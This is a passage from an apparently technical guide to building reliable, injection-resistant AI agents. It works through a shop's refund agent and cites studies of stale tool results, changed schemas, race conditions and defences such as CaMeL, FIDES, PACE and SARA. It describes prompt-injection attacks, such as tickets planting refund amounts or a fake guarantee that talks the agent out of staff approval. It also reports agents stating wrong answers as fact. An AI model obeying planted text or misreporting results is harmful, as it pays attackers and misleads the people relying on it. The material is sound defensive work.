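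| Change between reading and acting | The customer cancels the order after the agent reads it, and the system refuses refunds on cancelled orders | A member of staff refunds the lamp by phone after the agent reads the order, and the agent pays again |

The refund system checks the reason code but not the refund limit, so an outdated reason code causes an error, while an outdated limit can cause a wrong payment.

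The causes also need separate remedies. Rereading the order shows the agent that a colleague has just paid the refund, but the agent has to reload the tool's description to learn that amounts are now in cents.

### Why accepted calls do more harm

A rejected call moves no money and returns an error message, so the agent can often correct the call and try again. A wrong call that is accepted sends the money and returns a normal confirmation. The shop may find out only when its accounts don't balance, since a customer who received too much has little reason to complain.

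Agents are also much better at noticing errors than wrong values. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) ran six models on 24 multi-step tasks, such as booking travel and managing files. In most runs, the test software introduced one fault. A tool timed out, disappeared, rejected a parameter as if someone had renamed it, or returned a plausible but wrong value, such as a number that was off by 20% to 60%. Another model then judged whether the agent had treated the result as a problem.

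| What the tool did | Agent treated the result as a problem |
|---|---|
| Timed out | 91.6% |
| Was no longer available | 91.2% |
| Rejected a renamed parameter | 91.2% |
| Returned a plausible wrong value | 58.8% |
| Worked correctly | 26.8% |

As the last row shows, agents sometimes reported problems when nothing was wrong, so some of the 58.8% may be false alarms that coincided with a real fault. The wrong values were also in results that the agent read. If a tool accepts a wrong refund, it may return a confirmation that contains no error, which should be even harder to catch.

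Kraishan added an instruction to check every tool result, but detection of wrong values didn't improve, going from 60.6% to 59.6%. That test covered only Claude Haiku 4.5, with and without extended reasoning. Across three model families, the reasoning versions noticed faults 9.3 percentage points less often than the ordinary versions. The reasoning versions changed their next action more often but were no more likely to finish in the right state.

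*When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford, 2026) found a similar pattern in 2,100 runs with four agents. When a tool rejected a request outright, the agents tended to admit failure. When it returned partial data, they stated a wrong answer as fact in up to 38% of runs. A monitor that checked the agent's work against the tools' structured output and flagged what to correct lowered the overall rate of such answers from 17.3% to 10.8%.

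These results favour checks in ordinary software over instructions to the model. They also suggest that the shop would benefit from making its refund system reject calls that it would currently accept but that would have the wrong effect.

### How often tools change

Interface drift means changes to a tool's name, description or schema after a developer has deployed an agent. It is common among tools that use the Model Context Protocol. *MCPEvol-Bench* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) examined 515 tool servers with 9,273 past versions. By the latest version, developers had modified 32.5% of the original tools and removed another 22.1%. It also checked 1,869 remotely hosted servers every week for three months, during which the share that worked fell from 72.7% to 52.0%.

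The benchmark uses 123 servers with 1,272 tools. Claude Opus 4.5 simulated the tools' developers, adding tools, rewriting descriptions and changing parameters while trying to keep the original functions working. Twelve models attempted 201 tasks with the original servers, then again after three and five rounds of changes. Another model scored how well they completed each task, from 1 to 10.

After five rounds, GPT-5.4's score fell 13.7%, from 7.23 to 6.24, and Claude Sonnet 4.6's fell 14.4%, from 7.22 to 6.18. Claude Opus 4.6's fell only about 5%. These models date from early 2026, and newer ones may decline less.

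The benchmark measures how well a task written for one set of tools still works after a change to another. It doesn't measure the effect of outdated tool descriptions, because the agents always saw the current ones. Badly formed calls hardly increased, but errors in planning and in interpreting results each rose by roughly 35%.

In one case, the user wanted morning trains from Beijing to Shanghai. The original ticket tool accepted city names, and the agent found every train between the two cities. A rewritten description included a note that another tool provided station codes. The agent looked up the codes and searched for trains between only one station in each city. Every call was valid, but the answer left out most of the stations, and the agent's score fell from perfect to 5.

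Adding tools and rewriting descriptions did the most damage, while removing redundant tools made little difference. Additions can cause problems even though existing calls still work, because they change the set of tools the agent chooses from. The shop should therefore rerun its tests even after an update described as fully compatible.

### When a tool disappears

Removing a tool that the task needs is more serious. *The World Won't Stay Still* (Li, Xie and colleagues, 2026) describes ProEvolve, a system that generates successive versions of a simulated online shop. It started with 51 tools and produced 50 sequences of changes, which gave 200 versions of the shop and 3,000 tasks. Each sequence first added a capability, such as paying in instalments, then added shortcuts, and finally removed some tools.

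Four of the five models tested completed a smaller share of each task's stages, on average, when tools were removed from the shop. Qwen3-235B dropped from 59% to 36%, and GPT-5 from 56% to 45%. GPT-5 also made 20.6 tool calls per task, up from 8.1, which Li and colleagues attribute to retrying tools that no longer worked. If each call costs money, these retries could run up a large bill, so the shop should cap them.

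ProEvolve generates new tasks for each version, so some of the difference may come from the tasks. But using a wrong or obsolete tool was the most common type of failure in every version, which suggests that the tools also contributed.

Li and colleagues also gave agents either the full record of their work in earlier versions or a summary of it. Most models made fewer tool calls but completed no more of the task, and some completed less, though DeepSeek-V3.2 improved with both. Agents can therefore keep using an old tool description from saved experience after the developer has replaced the official one.

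### Changes that no error reveals

Some updates change what a tool does without changing its name, parameters or types. In *Accepted but Wrong*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied such changes in the programming languages and databases that other software runs on. In one example, a program runs without an error on both the old and new versions of Python, but the new version adds decimal numbers more accurately, so its totals no longer match those already stored in a company's ledger.

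Chen and colleagues built 73 tasks from 60 documented changes in Python, Node.js and SQLite. In each task, a model had to repair an old program so that it did the same job on the new version. A check then determined whether to release the repair, and hidden tests showed whether it was correct. In the main experiments, models chose repairs from a fixed menu, so the researchers could run every possible repair through each check.

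Checks that used only typical inputs let through 41.0% of the wrong repairs. Adding one input written to test the change described in the release notes cut this to 6.5%. Both checks blocked about 1% of correct repairs. GPT-5.6-luna, an inexpensive model that read the release notes but never saw the program, wrote up to three inputs per task, and with those the rate was 7.0%.

The shop can use the same approach. Suppose that, according to its release notes, the refund system now issues refunds above $100 as store credit unless the call specifies cash. A test with the $64 lamp would pass, but one with the $150 chair would fail if it checks how the customer was paid and not only whether the call succeeded.

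One extra test isn't enough for every change. Chen and colleagues added wrong repairs designed to match the old program's output on typical inputs, and 16.8% of those still passed. When models wrote whole programs instead of choosing from a menu, the extra input reduced the share of wrong programs released from 51.7% to 11.4% for gpt-oss-20b, but only from 71.3% to 48.1% for GPT-5.6-luna. The GPT-5.6-luna figures are based on only 23 wrong programs because the model wrote few. None of these experiments involved live tool calls or web services, which can change without release notes.

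### Reloading a changed schema

The shop's software can detect many changes by computing a fingerprint of each tool's description and schema. The fingerprint is a short code that changes whenever the text does.

```
At the start of each conversation:
1.  download the tool list and compute each tool's fingerprint
2.  compare it with the fingerprint of the last tested version
      same       → continue
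      different  → switch off any tool that can change records
                   or move money, and alert the developer

Before switching a tool back on:
3.  write a test for each change in the release notes
4.  run all the tests against a test copy of the tool
5.  give the model the new description, and delete saved notes
    about the old one
6.  store the new fingerprint and the tool's version number

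During a conversation:
7.  send the tool's version number with every call
8.  if the tool rejects that number, go back to step 1
```

Step 2 stops the agent from issuing refunds until someone reviews the change, so staff must handle refunds in the meantime. The shop could load the new description immediately if the tool only reads data. Loading every description automatically would be risky, because each description goes into the model's input and a compromised server could put instructions in it.

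A fingerprint can't reveal a change in behaviour if the description stays the same. Step 7 covers some of these cases. For example, if the refund system's developers raise its version number when they switch from dollars to cents, the system can reject a call that carries the old number. The customer then waits a little longer for the correct refund instead of receiving 64 cents.

### Values that go out of date during a task

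Even if the index is current, a value can become outdated after the agent reads it. For example, a customer may ask about a refund in the morning and not answer the agent's question until the evening. By then the order's status has changed, but the morning's result is still in the conversation history.

Login credentials are another example. *Accepted but Wrong* describes earlier work that included six public tasks in which a model had to repair a sequence of web requests. In three of them, the instructions required logging in again, but the repaired sequence reused an old access token. The test server accepted the token, so a check only for successful requests passed all three.

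The simplest remedy is to reread the record just before writing to it:

```
1.  the model proposes a refund
2.  ordinary software reads the order and the refund limit again
3.  compare them with the values that the model used
      same       → send the refund
      different  → send nothing, give the model the new values,
                   and let it decide again
```

Software should do the rereading, because a model may rely on the result already in its history instead. This adds one or two lookups to each refund, which is little extra work for a payment. The order can still change in the short gap between steps 2 and 3.

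### Genuine results in the wrong place

An accurate tool result can still mislead an agent that should not have received it. Agent software saves results so that it can resume after a crash, pass work between processes or avoid repeating a lookup. A bug can attach a saved result to the wrong conversation. *TRAP* (Zhi, Zhang et al., 2026) cites a production report of this problem in LangGraph.js, a framework for building agents, and CVE-2026-25536, a flaw in a Model Context Protocol software development kit that could send one client's data to another.

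The ReplayBench benchmark recreates the problem by saving a real tool result and delivering it, unaltered, where it doesn't belong. For example, one agent checks the status of order 1837. A second agent, which is supposed to cancel order 2941, receives that result and cancels order 1837 instead. A separate program then inspects the simulated system and counts a final-state error if the wrong thing has changed.

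The main experiment used results from another task. It covered eight models, three agent frameworks and seven settings, including email, banking and file sharing, with ten runs of each combination. On average, 64.9% of runs ended in a final-state error. The average error rate varied little by framework, from 60.7% to 68.6%, but widely by model, from 1.9% to 96.7%.

Zhi and colleagues also compared a reused result with an injected instruction to act on the wrong item. The last two columns below give their figures for file sharing with the LlamaIndex framework.

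| Model | Average error, all settings and frameworks | File sharing, reused result | File sharing, injected instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 96.7% | 100% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 94.3% | 100% | 10% |
| GPT-5.5 | 87.6% | 70% | 40% |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 84.3% | 90% | No valid runs |
| GLM-5.3 | 71.9% | 80% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 61.0% | 20% | Not reported |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 21.9% | 0% | 20% |
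| Claude Opus 5 | 1.9% | 0% | 0% |

DeepSeek-V4-Pro ignored every injected instruction but acted on every reused result. A reused result contains no suspicious text, so neither resistance to prompt injection nor the injection filters from the earlier section would give much protection against it.

These rates probably overstate the danger for an ordinary agent. In the prompt that Zhi and colleagues reproduce, the user tells the agent to check a particular attachment, but adds that if the check is still in progress, the agent may act on any approved item already in the session. That comes close to inviting the agent to use a leftover result.

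### Results from an earlier state

A result can concern the right order and still be wrong to use. ReplayBench includes an approval that someone has since withdrawn, a result that makes the agent repeat a completed action, and results that arrive out of sequence. Zhi and colleagues tested all three types in file sharing with all eight models and three frameworks. For each type, at least 21 of the 24 model-framework combinations failed in every run.

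Qwen3.8-Max rejected every result about the wrong file but failed every time the result was about the right file but outdated. Checking that the order number matches is therefore not enough, because an agent with an outdated result could correctly identify order 5512 and still refund it twice.

GPT-5.5 with LlamaIndex had an average error rate of 98.9% across all 19 benchmark settings. Because that figure covers only one model and one framework, the lower average of 64.9% is the better guide to how models differ.

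Showing the model how old a result was helped only a little. Zhi and colleagues added fields for the result's age and the version of the record it described, then tested GPT-5.5 on file sharing. For the most outdated results, errors fell from 100% to 60% of runs. The fields made no difference for fresher results from the wrong task.

Stating plainly in the model's input that the earlier approval had been revoked worked better, and errors fell to 20%. In one of the remaining failures, the model shared the file without mentioning the revocation. As the previous section described, stating the end date in an outdated document had a similar effect.

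### Checking results in software

Zhi and colleagues then moved the decision from the model to the software that passes calls to the tools. They tried three checks:

- **Matching the call.** Each request gets an identifier, and the software delivers a result only if its identifier matches the request that is waiting for an answer.
- **Single-use tickets.** Each result comes with a ticket that permits one action in one session. The software refuses an action whose ticket is missing, used or from another session.
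- **Matching the state.** Each record has a number that increases whenever something relevant changes. The software refuses an action based on a result with an older number.

Each check removed every final-state error in the cases tested, and none blocked a legitimate action. The cases covered GPT-5.5 with LlamaIndex in email and file sharing, so they show that the checks can work but provide little evidence of how often they would interfere with legitimate work at a busy company.

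Matching the call kept the wrong result from reaching the model. With the other two checks, the model still saw the result and attempted the wrong action in 80% to 100% of runs, but the software refused it. The shop could match calls to keep conversations separate and use one of the other checks to protect payments.

A simpler check compared only the item in the result with the item in the task. It blocked results about the wrong file but never stopped the agent from repeating a completed action.

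### Changes between reading and acting

Programmers call the remaining problem a time-of-check to time-of-use fault. A program checks a condition, the condition changes, and the program then acts as though it still held. The change can come from a deliberate attack or from a colleague's ordinary work.

In *Mind the Gap*, Lilienthal and Hong (2025) looked for this fault in the correct call sequences for 66 AgentDojo tasks that require at least two tool calls. In 56 tasks, an early call read something that a later call assumed was unchanged. Almost any agent that looks something up before acting is therefore exposed, including the shop's.

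Three defences were tested with GPT-4o, a 2024 model. Rewriting the user's request to encourage safer plans reduced vulnerable plans from 55 to 53. A monitor that looked for risky pairs of calls caught 25% of vulnerable cases in the reference sequences and 14% in the agent's own plans. It judged each pair from the tool descriptions alone, without the user's request.

The third defence combined two calls into one tool, so the model no longer had to read the first result before making the second call. With all three defences in place, the share of runs containing a vulnerable sequence fell from 12% to 8%, or from about eight runs to five. The average gap between the two calls fell from 1.77 seconds to 0.08 seconds.

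Shortening the gap helps less than those numbers suggest, because the longest waits have nothing to do with the model's speed. Suppose that other people change a disputed order once a day on average, at random times. By the reasoning used earlier for index refreshes, the chance that it has changed *t* days after the agent read it is:

```
1 − e^(−t)

after 1.77 seconds    0.002%
after 10 minutes      0.7%
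after 12 hours        39%
```

Non-malicious changes pose almost no risk to an agent that acts immediately, but an agent that waits overnight for a manager's approval should assume that the order may have changed by morning. An attacker who can see or guess when the agent acts can time a change deliberately, so even 0.08 seconds may be long enough.

### A conditional refund

A conditional write removes the gap. The agent's software sends the version number of the record the agent read, and the tool makes the change only if that version is still current. In the shop, each order would have a version number that goes up by one whenever its price, status or refunded amount changes. The refund tool would take two more parameters, the order's version number and the refund policy's version number.

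```
1.  The agent reads order 5512.
        price 64    refunded 0     version 3

2.  A member of staff refunds the lamp by phone.
        price 64    refunded 64    version 4

3.  The agent's call arrives.
        create_refund(order_id="5512", amount=64.00,
                      reason_code="DAMAGED_IN_TRANSIT",
                      order_version=3, policy_version=8)

4.  The refund system compares 3 with 4, pays nothing,
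    and returns "order has changed".

5.  The shop's software rereads the order and gives it to the model.

6.  The agent tells the customer that the money is already on its way.
```

Without the version numbers, the call in step 3 would have paid the customer a second time. If nobody had changed the order, it would still have been at version 3, and the refund would have succeeded and raised it to version 4.

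The comparison and the change must happen as a single operation. If the refund system first compared the versions and then updated the order separately, another refund could slip in between. A database can do both in one command:

```
UPDATE orders
SET    refunded = refunded + 64, version = version + 1
WHERE  order_id = '5512' AND version = 3
```

If the order is no longer at version 3, the command changes no rows, so the refund system rejects the call. When the payment goes through a bank, the same database transaction should also record a pending payment, which a separate program can then send. That way, a crash can't leave the order marked as refunded with no record that the customer is still owed money.

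Including the policy version in the call lets the refund system catch an agent that is using an outdated refund limit. An agent that has read version 7 of the policy, which sets a limit of $200, would send `policy_version=7`, and the refund system would reject the call because the current version is 8. The refund system still wouldn't need to know the limit. The version check doesn't catch an agent that reads the current policy and misapplies it, so parameter validation has to address that error.

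The shop's software should fill in both version numbers from the records it fetched. If the model wrote them, it could copy a number from the wrong result or guess. The version number should also stay the same when a change doesn't affect refunds, such as a new delivery note. Otherwise the system will keep rejecting valid refunds on orders that change often, and staff may be tempted to switch the check off.

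Web services can use a standard HTTP header, `If-Match`, for the same purpose. Developers choosing between outside tools should find out whether each one supports it, since they usually can't add a version check to someone else's system.

### One-time keys against repeated refunds

A version check doesn't show whether the agent's earlier call worked. Suppose the refund system refunds the customer for the lamp, but the connection fails before the confirmation arrives. The call times out, and the agent tries again. The version check rejects the retry, but if the software rereads the order and lets the model send a new call with the new version number, the customer could be refunded twice.

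In Kraishan's tests, agents called the same tool at least three times in a row in 21.4% of the runs with a timeout. They usually changed the parameters, and only 1.1% of those runs contained three identical calls in a row. Software that blocks only exact duplicates would miss most of the retries.

A one-time key, which payment companies often call an idempotency key, identifies the effect the shop wants to happen once. Every attempt to achieve that effect carries the same key.

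```
1.  When the customer reports the damage, the shop's software
    opens claim 2207 for the lamp.

2.  Every refund call for that claim carries the key "claim-2207".

3.  The refund system looks up the key.
      new                          → save the key and make the refund
                                     as one operation, then save the result
      used, same order and amount  → return the saved result, pay nothing
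      used, different details      → reject the call
```

The software has to use one key per claim, because if it created a new key for each attempt, every retry would look like a new refund. The model also shouldn't be able to open claims freely, because it could mistakenly open a second one for the same lamp. The software could allow one open claim per item and send any further claims to staff.

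The refund system should look up the key before it compares version numbers. A retry of a successful refund then returns the original confirmation, and the agent can give the customer a correct answer. If the system compared version numbers first, the agent would receive a changed-order error because its own refund had changed the order.

### Tools that support neither

Many outside tools accept neither version numbers nor one-time keys. The shop can route every refund to such a tool through its own software, which can store the keys, compare the versions, and handle one refund per order at a time. This software can't protect against changes that staff make directly in the other company's system in the short time between the version check and the refund.

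The software can also reread the order after each refund and compare the refunded total with the amount it expected. This would catch a payment of 64 cents within seconds. It wouldn't undo the mistake, so it suits actions the shop can correct, such as an underpaid refund. A person should first approve any action that nobody can reverse, such as a bank transfer to a stranger, and the software should reread the order between the approval and the transfer.

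## Tracking where each value came from

A version number lets the refund system reject a call based on an outdated order, but it doesn't show whether the agent took the refund amount from the order database or from a stranger's ticket. To find out, the shop's software has to record each value's source and keep that record with the value until the agent calls a tool.

This approach can stop a harmful refund even after the model has followed instructions in a hostile document, because ordinary software makes the final decision. Its main drawback is that it also blocks a lot of legitimate work.

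### Trust labels

A trust label records who could have written a piece of text. The shop could use three, from most to least trusted:

- `shop`, for policy pages, order prices and anything else that only staff or the shop's own software can write
- `customer`, for what the current customer types
- `outside`, for tickets, web pages and anything else that a stranger may have written

Every input gets a label based on its source when it arrives. Software should assign the labels, because a hostile document could cause a model to assign the wrong ones.

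A value derived from several inputs takes the label of the least trusted one. A summary of a policy page and a ticket is therefore labeled `outside`, even if every sentence in it comes from the policy page. Nobody can reliably tell which inputs affected which words of a model's output, so the software assumes that every input affected all of it.

Labels for secrecy combine in a similar way. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) gives each item a list of people who may read it. Only people on every list may read something derived from several items. If Ana and the staff may read the notes on one order, and Ben and the staff may read the notes on another, only the staff may read a summary of both.

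Information-flow control methods label data and limit where it may go. Programmers applied them to ordinary software for decades before anyone applied them to agents. They are harder to apply to a language model because it may reword a value or use it without copying it.

### Labelling the shop's refund call

Suppose that the shop's software can trace each parameter of the 64-dollar lamp refund separately. The labels and the rules for them might look like this:

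| Parameter | Where the value came from | Its label | Labels that the rule permits |
|---|---|---|---|
| `order_id` | The customer's message | `customer` | `shop` or `customer` |
| `amount` | The price in the order database | `shop` | `shop` only |
| `reason_code` | The customer's description of the damage | `customer` | `shop` or `customer` |

Under its rule, `amount` may not be derived from a customer ticket. If a ticket contains an instruction to refund 100 dollars and the agent copies that figure into a call, the figure has the label `outside`, and the software blocks the call. A customer who simply asks for 150 dollars can't set the amount either.

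If applied strictly, the combination rule would label the price `customer`, because the software looked it up with an order number the customer supplied. The shop needs an exception to this rule. If `get_order` first confirms that the order belongs to the logged-in customer, the software can safely label the price `shop`. Raising a label after a check like this is called endorsement.

In an ordinary agent, the model writes all three parameters after reading everything the retriever returned, which in the lamp example included an old ticket about a broken vase. Every parameter would then have the label `outside`, and the software would refuse a legitimate refund. CaMeL and FIDES address this by keeping untrusted text away from the model that decides what to do.

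### CaMeL: planning before reading

CaMeL, a design from Google DeepMind, fixes the agent's plan before any model reads untrusted data. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe how it works:

1. A planning model reads the user's request and writes a short program in a restricted form of Python. It never sees the documents or tool results that the program will use.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and calls the tools.
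3. When a step requires understanding a document, the interpreter passes the text to another model, which has no tools and returns a value in a set format, such as an email address.
4. The interpreter records where each value came from and who may read it.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter applies the developer's rules to the call and to these records, and allows or refuses it.

For the lamp, the program might be:

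```
order  = get_order("5512")
page   = search_policy("refund limit damaged item")
limit  = ask_reader("What is the refund limit?", page, number)

if order.price <= limit:
    create_refund("5512", order.price, "DAMAGED_IN_TRANSIT")
else:
    pass_to_staff("5512")
```

If the search returned a hostile ticket with the policy page, the ticket couldn't add a line to this program. At worst, it could make the reading model return the wrong limit. Separating the two models therefore doesn't stop an attacker from changing a value inside a legitimate call. The interpreter's records are meant to catch that, since a limit taken from a ticket would have the label `outside`.

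*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo, with comparable task performance. In Ji and colleagues' comparison, CaMeL also stopped most attacks and used fewer tokens than an unprotected agent, but it completed about a quarter fewer ordinary tasks.

Many of those losses follow from the design. The planner can write conditions into the program in advance, as in the refund example, but it can't add steps after seeing a tool result, so it can't handle a request such as "do what the warehouse's email asks". *PACE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested CaMeL on AgentDyn, a benchmark in which later steps often depend on what earlier ones return. CaMeL completed none of the tasks with two models and 3.75% with another, while unprotected agents completed 63% to 75%.

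Developers also have to write the rules and maintain the interpreter. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) criticises using even a restricted form of Python, because features such as error handling make it hard to prove where information can flow. It recommends a language designed for security instead.

CaMeL checks each call only when the program reaches it, so it may do a lot of work before refusing the last step. Nikolaou and colleagues' extension, CaMeLoT, examines every route through the program before running any of it. One of its rules forbids payments that use an amount or recipient from an untrusted source. If a route breaks a rule, CaMeLoT describes the problem to the planning model, which can rewrite the program. CaMeLoT treats loops cautiously and may reject some safe programs.

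CaMeL assumes that the user is trustworthy, which is reasonable for an employee's email assistant. But the shop's customer may be the attacker, as in the chair example, and the planning model would write its program based on that customer's message. For common requests such as refunds, the shop's developers could write the program themselves and let the model supply only the order number and the reason.

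### FIDES: hiding untrusted text during the task

FIDES, the system that Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, lets the model plan as it goes. It hides untrusted text from the model until the model asks to see it:

1. Software labels each tool result for trust and secrecy.
2. If part of a result is less trusted than the conversation so far, the software stores that part and shows the model only a name for it, such as `#ticket_1.body`.
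3. The model can use this name in a tool call, and the software fills in the text.
4. The model can also send a question about the hidden text to an isolated model without tools. The software stores the answer under a new name and gives it the same low label.
5. If the model opens the hidden text, everything it writes afterwards takes the lower label.
6. Before each call, the software checks the labels of the parameters and of the conversation that led to the call.

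Costa and colleagues use two basic rules. An action that changes something must come from a trusted conversation and use trusted parameters, and a message may contain only information that all its recipients are allowed to read. Developers can relax the first rule for particular parameters. For example, an agent might send a summary of an untrusted web page, provided that the page's content didn't determine the recipient.

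In the lamp example, the model would read the policy page normally and see only a name in place of the vase ticket. It wouldn't need to open the ticket, so the refund would go through.

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. An unprotected agent carried out 152 attacks. FIDES still carried out 21 with its checks switched off, because the model sometimes opened hostile text and followed its instructions. With the checks on, no attack broke the rules.

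That zero comes from a manual review. AgentDojo's scoring counted three attacks as successful, but Costa and colleagues excluded cases where the software had blocked the call or the rules permitted the action. The result therefore doesn't rule out harm that the rules allow. For example, a hostile email could still make the isolated model return an empty summary.

The next table shows the percentage of ordinary tasks the agents completed when nobody attacked them. The last column gives the share of tasks in which the agent must see a result before choosing the next step.

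| AgentDojo setting | No protection | Label checks, all text visible | FIDES with label checks | Tasks that depend on a result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% | 5.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% | 10.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% | 43.8% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% | 42.9% |

Hiding text let the agent complete many of the tasks that label checks alone had blocked, except in the travel setting, where the rules already allowed most of the necessary actions. GPT-4o also made mistakes with the names of hidden text. With o1, a stronger model from 2024, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks instead of 41%.

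Some failures would remain even with a perfect model. In several banking tasks, the user asks the agent to read a file and follow its instructions. Opening the file lowers the conversation's label, so the software blocks the payment. The software can't distinguish a genuine bill from a forged one, and both contain instructions to pay.

Costa and colleagues give no figures for extra time or tokens. They note that each query to the isolated model adds a step, and that their software sends these queries one at a time. Handling several at once should reduce the delay.

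### PACE: checking each parameter against the request

Work in 2026 has moved towards deciding what each parameter may do, instead of keeping untrusted text away from the whole plan. PACE lets the model read everything and checks each call just before the tool executes it:

1. It freezes the call, so that nothing can change during the check.
2. It compares each parameter with values from earlier steps and records their origins.
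3. It looks for a path from untrusted or secret text to a harmful effect.
4. It checks whether the user's own request permits the effect, including the target, the parameters and any spending limit.

The software works out these permissions from the user's authenticated request alone, so a document can't extend them. In the tested version, a call that failed the path check could still go ahead if it passed the permission check.

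Li and colleagues compared PACE with CaMeL on AgentDojo. The attack columns show the most successful of three types of attack.

| Model | Attacks, no defence | Attacks, CaMeL | Attacks, PACE | Tasks, no defence | Tasks, CaMeL | Tasks, PACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3.8-27B | 48.0% | 0.3% | 0% | 62.6% | 35.1% | 59.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 99.8% | 28.1% | 5.1% | 75.7% | 60.0% | 75.3% |
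| GPT-5.6-luna | 100% | 36.1% | 8.1% | 73.8% | 57.0% | 72.1% |

PACE did better than CaMeL on both measures, but the attack rates should be read with caution. In OpenAI's tests, planted text rarely worked against the Luna model. Those attacks were different, but a rate of 100% suggests that Li and colleagues' agent was unusually easy to attack. CaMeL also did much worse here than in Ji and colleagues' tests with two of the three models.

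Results for FIDES vary in the same way. Depending on the model, 24% to 40% of the attacks in WASP, a test of browser agents, succeeded against Li and colleagues' version. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, built a similar agent on FIDES, labelled every user's post as untrusted, and blocked every WASP attack. These designs guarantee only that the software enforces its rules on correctly labelled data, so an agent with a missing label or a loose rule can still be vulnerable.

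Li and colleagues also switched PACE's checks on and off for 198 AgentDojo cases with the Qwen model. Without a defence, 37.4% of attacks succeeded and the agent completed 76.8% of tasks. The path check stopped every attack but reduced task completion to 13.6%. The permission check also stopped every attack and left completion at 64.6%. The full system completed 67.2% of tasks.

In this test, knowing what the user had permitted was much more useful than knowing which text had influenced a call. But checking permission alone can miss attacks. When Li and colleagues examined all 629 combinations of a user's task and an attacker's goal in AgentDojo, the attacker's calls went beyond what the user had authorised in only 60%. If a customer asks for a refund and an attacker only raises the amount, the permission check would miss the change unless the permission also covered the amount or its source.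 The shop therefore needs its `amount` rule as well.

Li and colleagues then let another model rewrite its attacks after seeing how the agent responded. It tried to reach 30 goals outside the user's permission, and reached 21 without a defence and none against PACE. With so few cases, the true success rate against PACE could still be as high as 11%. The researchers also proved that a stricter version of PACE blocks the paths that its software records, but every experiment used the looser version, to which that proof doesn't fully apply. They don't report how much time the checks add.

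### SARA: separating a prompt to act from permission to act

Legitimate tasks often require an agent to act on something it has just read. *When Tool Outputs Become Commands* (August 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to find the quarterly report and send it to Alice. To do this, the agent has to use the file identifier it finds in a search result. The same result may contain a request to send a copy to an attacker. Both the identifier and the request influence what the agent does, but the user authorised only sending the report to Alice.

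The paper's system, SARA, keeps separate records of what prompted an action and what permits it. An isolated model checks each tool result for text that suggests an action. SARA records the suggested actions and parameters, but it doesn't remove the text or treat it as malicious. From then on, it reviews calls that have real effects more closely. These calls pass only if they are supported by the user's request or by earlier steps that were themselves authorised and succeeded.

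SARA also prevents a suspicious value from becoming acceptable just because it appears again. Suppose that a ticket tells the shop's agent to refund order 7781, which belongs to the attacker. The agent looks up that order, and the database returns a genuine record containing the number 7781. A simple label system might treat the number as coming from the shop. SARA still records that the ticket introduced the number, and it doesn't count the lookup as permission to refund the order.

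Across SARA's four main settings on AgentDojo and AgentDyn, at most 0.63% of attacks succeeded, and the agent stayed competitive with other defended agents at ordinary tasks. This is encouraging because AgentDyn includes the kind of task that CaMeL could hardly complete. But SARA still relies on judgments about meaning, so it can't offer the same guarantee as a fixed rule on correctly labelled data.

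### Rewriting and summarising

Software can easily keep a record of a value's origin while copying the value, but that record is often lost once a model rewrites it. PACE looks for exact matches and simple encodings of known values, but it misses paraphrases, translations and short fragments. It can also find false matches, because a short value such as 150 may appear in an order, a ticket and a delivery note without any connection between them.

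*Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem with NeuroTaint, which examines the record of an agent's work after the agent has finished. NeuroTaint adds a unique code to each outside text and checks whether the code appears in a later tool call. It then looks for shared wording and uses embeddings to look for similar meaning. It also compares the call with small sections of long documents, because one hostile paragraph has little effect on the embedding of a whole page.

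Cai and colleagues tested NeuroTaint on 400 scenarios that they wrote for 20 agent frameworks, with GPT-4.1 mini as the agent's model. Outside text reached or influenced an important tool call in half of them. NeuroTaint detected 187 of these 200 and raised 16 false alarms in the other 200. It found all 60 cases in which a code or some of the original wording survived, but only 75 of the 85 that depended mainly on similar meaning. Most of the misses involved repeated paraphrasing or text that the agent had saved and retrieved later.

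When tested as a detector, FIDES did little better than chance, with 108 correct detections and 106 false alarms. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because FIDES is designed to stop risky calls in advance and to assume that anything the model has read may have influenced it. On two older sets of unsafe agent behaviour, the two systems performed almost equally.

NeuroTaint added 0.25 seconds per run on average. It runs afterwards, so it can't stop a refund, but the shop could use it to find other refunds that depended on a ticket later found to be hostile. For payments, it is better not to make the model retype important values. The model can request a refund of "the price of this order", and the software can insert the price and its label directly from the database.

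### Influence without copying

Untrusted text can also change a decision without appearing anywhere in the call. The tickets about the invented carrier guarantee did this by persuading the agent that it didn't need staff approval. The order number was the customer's own, the reason code was valid, and the amount of 150 dollars was the chair's real price in the database, so every parameter would pass the rules in the shop's table.

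The software therefore has to label the decision to make a call as well as the parameters. FIDES does this by lowering the label of the whole conversation once the model opens untrusted text. In a CaMeL program, the software would have to label each condition and apply that label to the calls that depend on it. If the refund limit came from a ticket, the comparison with the price would be untrusted, and so would the decision to refund.

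Luo and colleagues applied a similar idea to searches. They labeled pages that the agent found through a term only one site had mentioned. Each label recorded what had led the agent to the page, even if the agent copied nothing from that site.

Restricting the reading model to short answers is only a partial defence. Costa and colleagues suggest that a rule could accept an untrusted yes or no, because such an answer is too short to contain an instruction, though they didn't use this option in their AgentDojo tests. It would be a sensible compromise for many questions, but if the agent asks whether a guarantee covers the chair, an attacker can succeed with just a false "yes".

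NeuroTaint handles hidden influence by asking a model whether the agent would still have made the call if the suspect text had been replaced with something neutral. It detected 37 of 40 such cases, and each question used 457 tokens on average. The model predicts what the agent would have done without rerunning the task, so the method is better suited to an investigation than to approving a payment.

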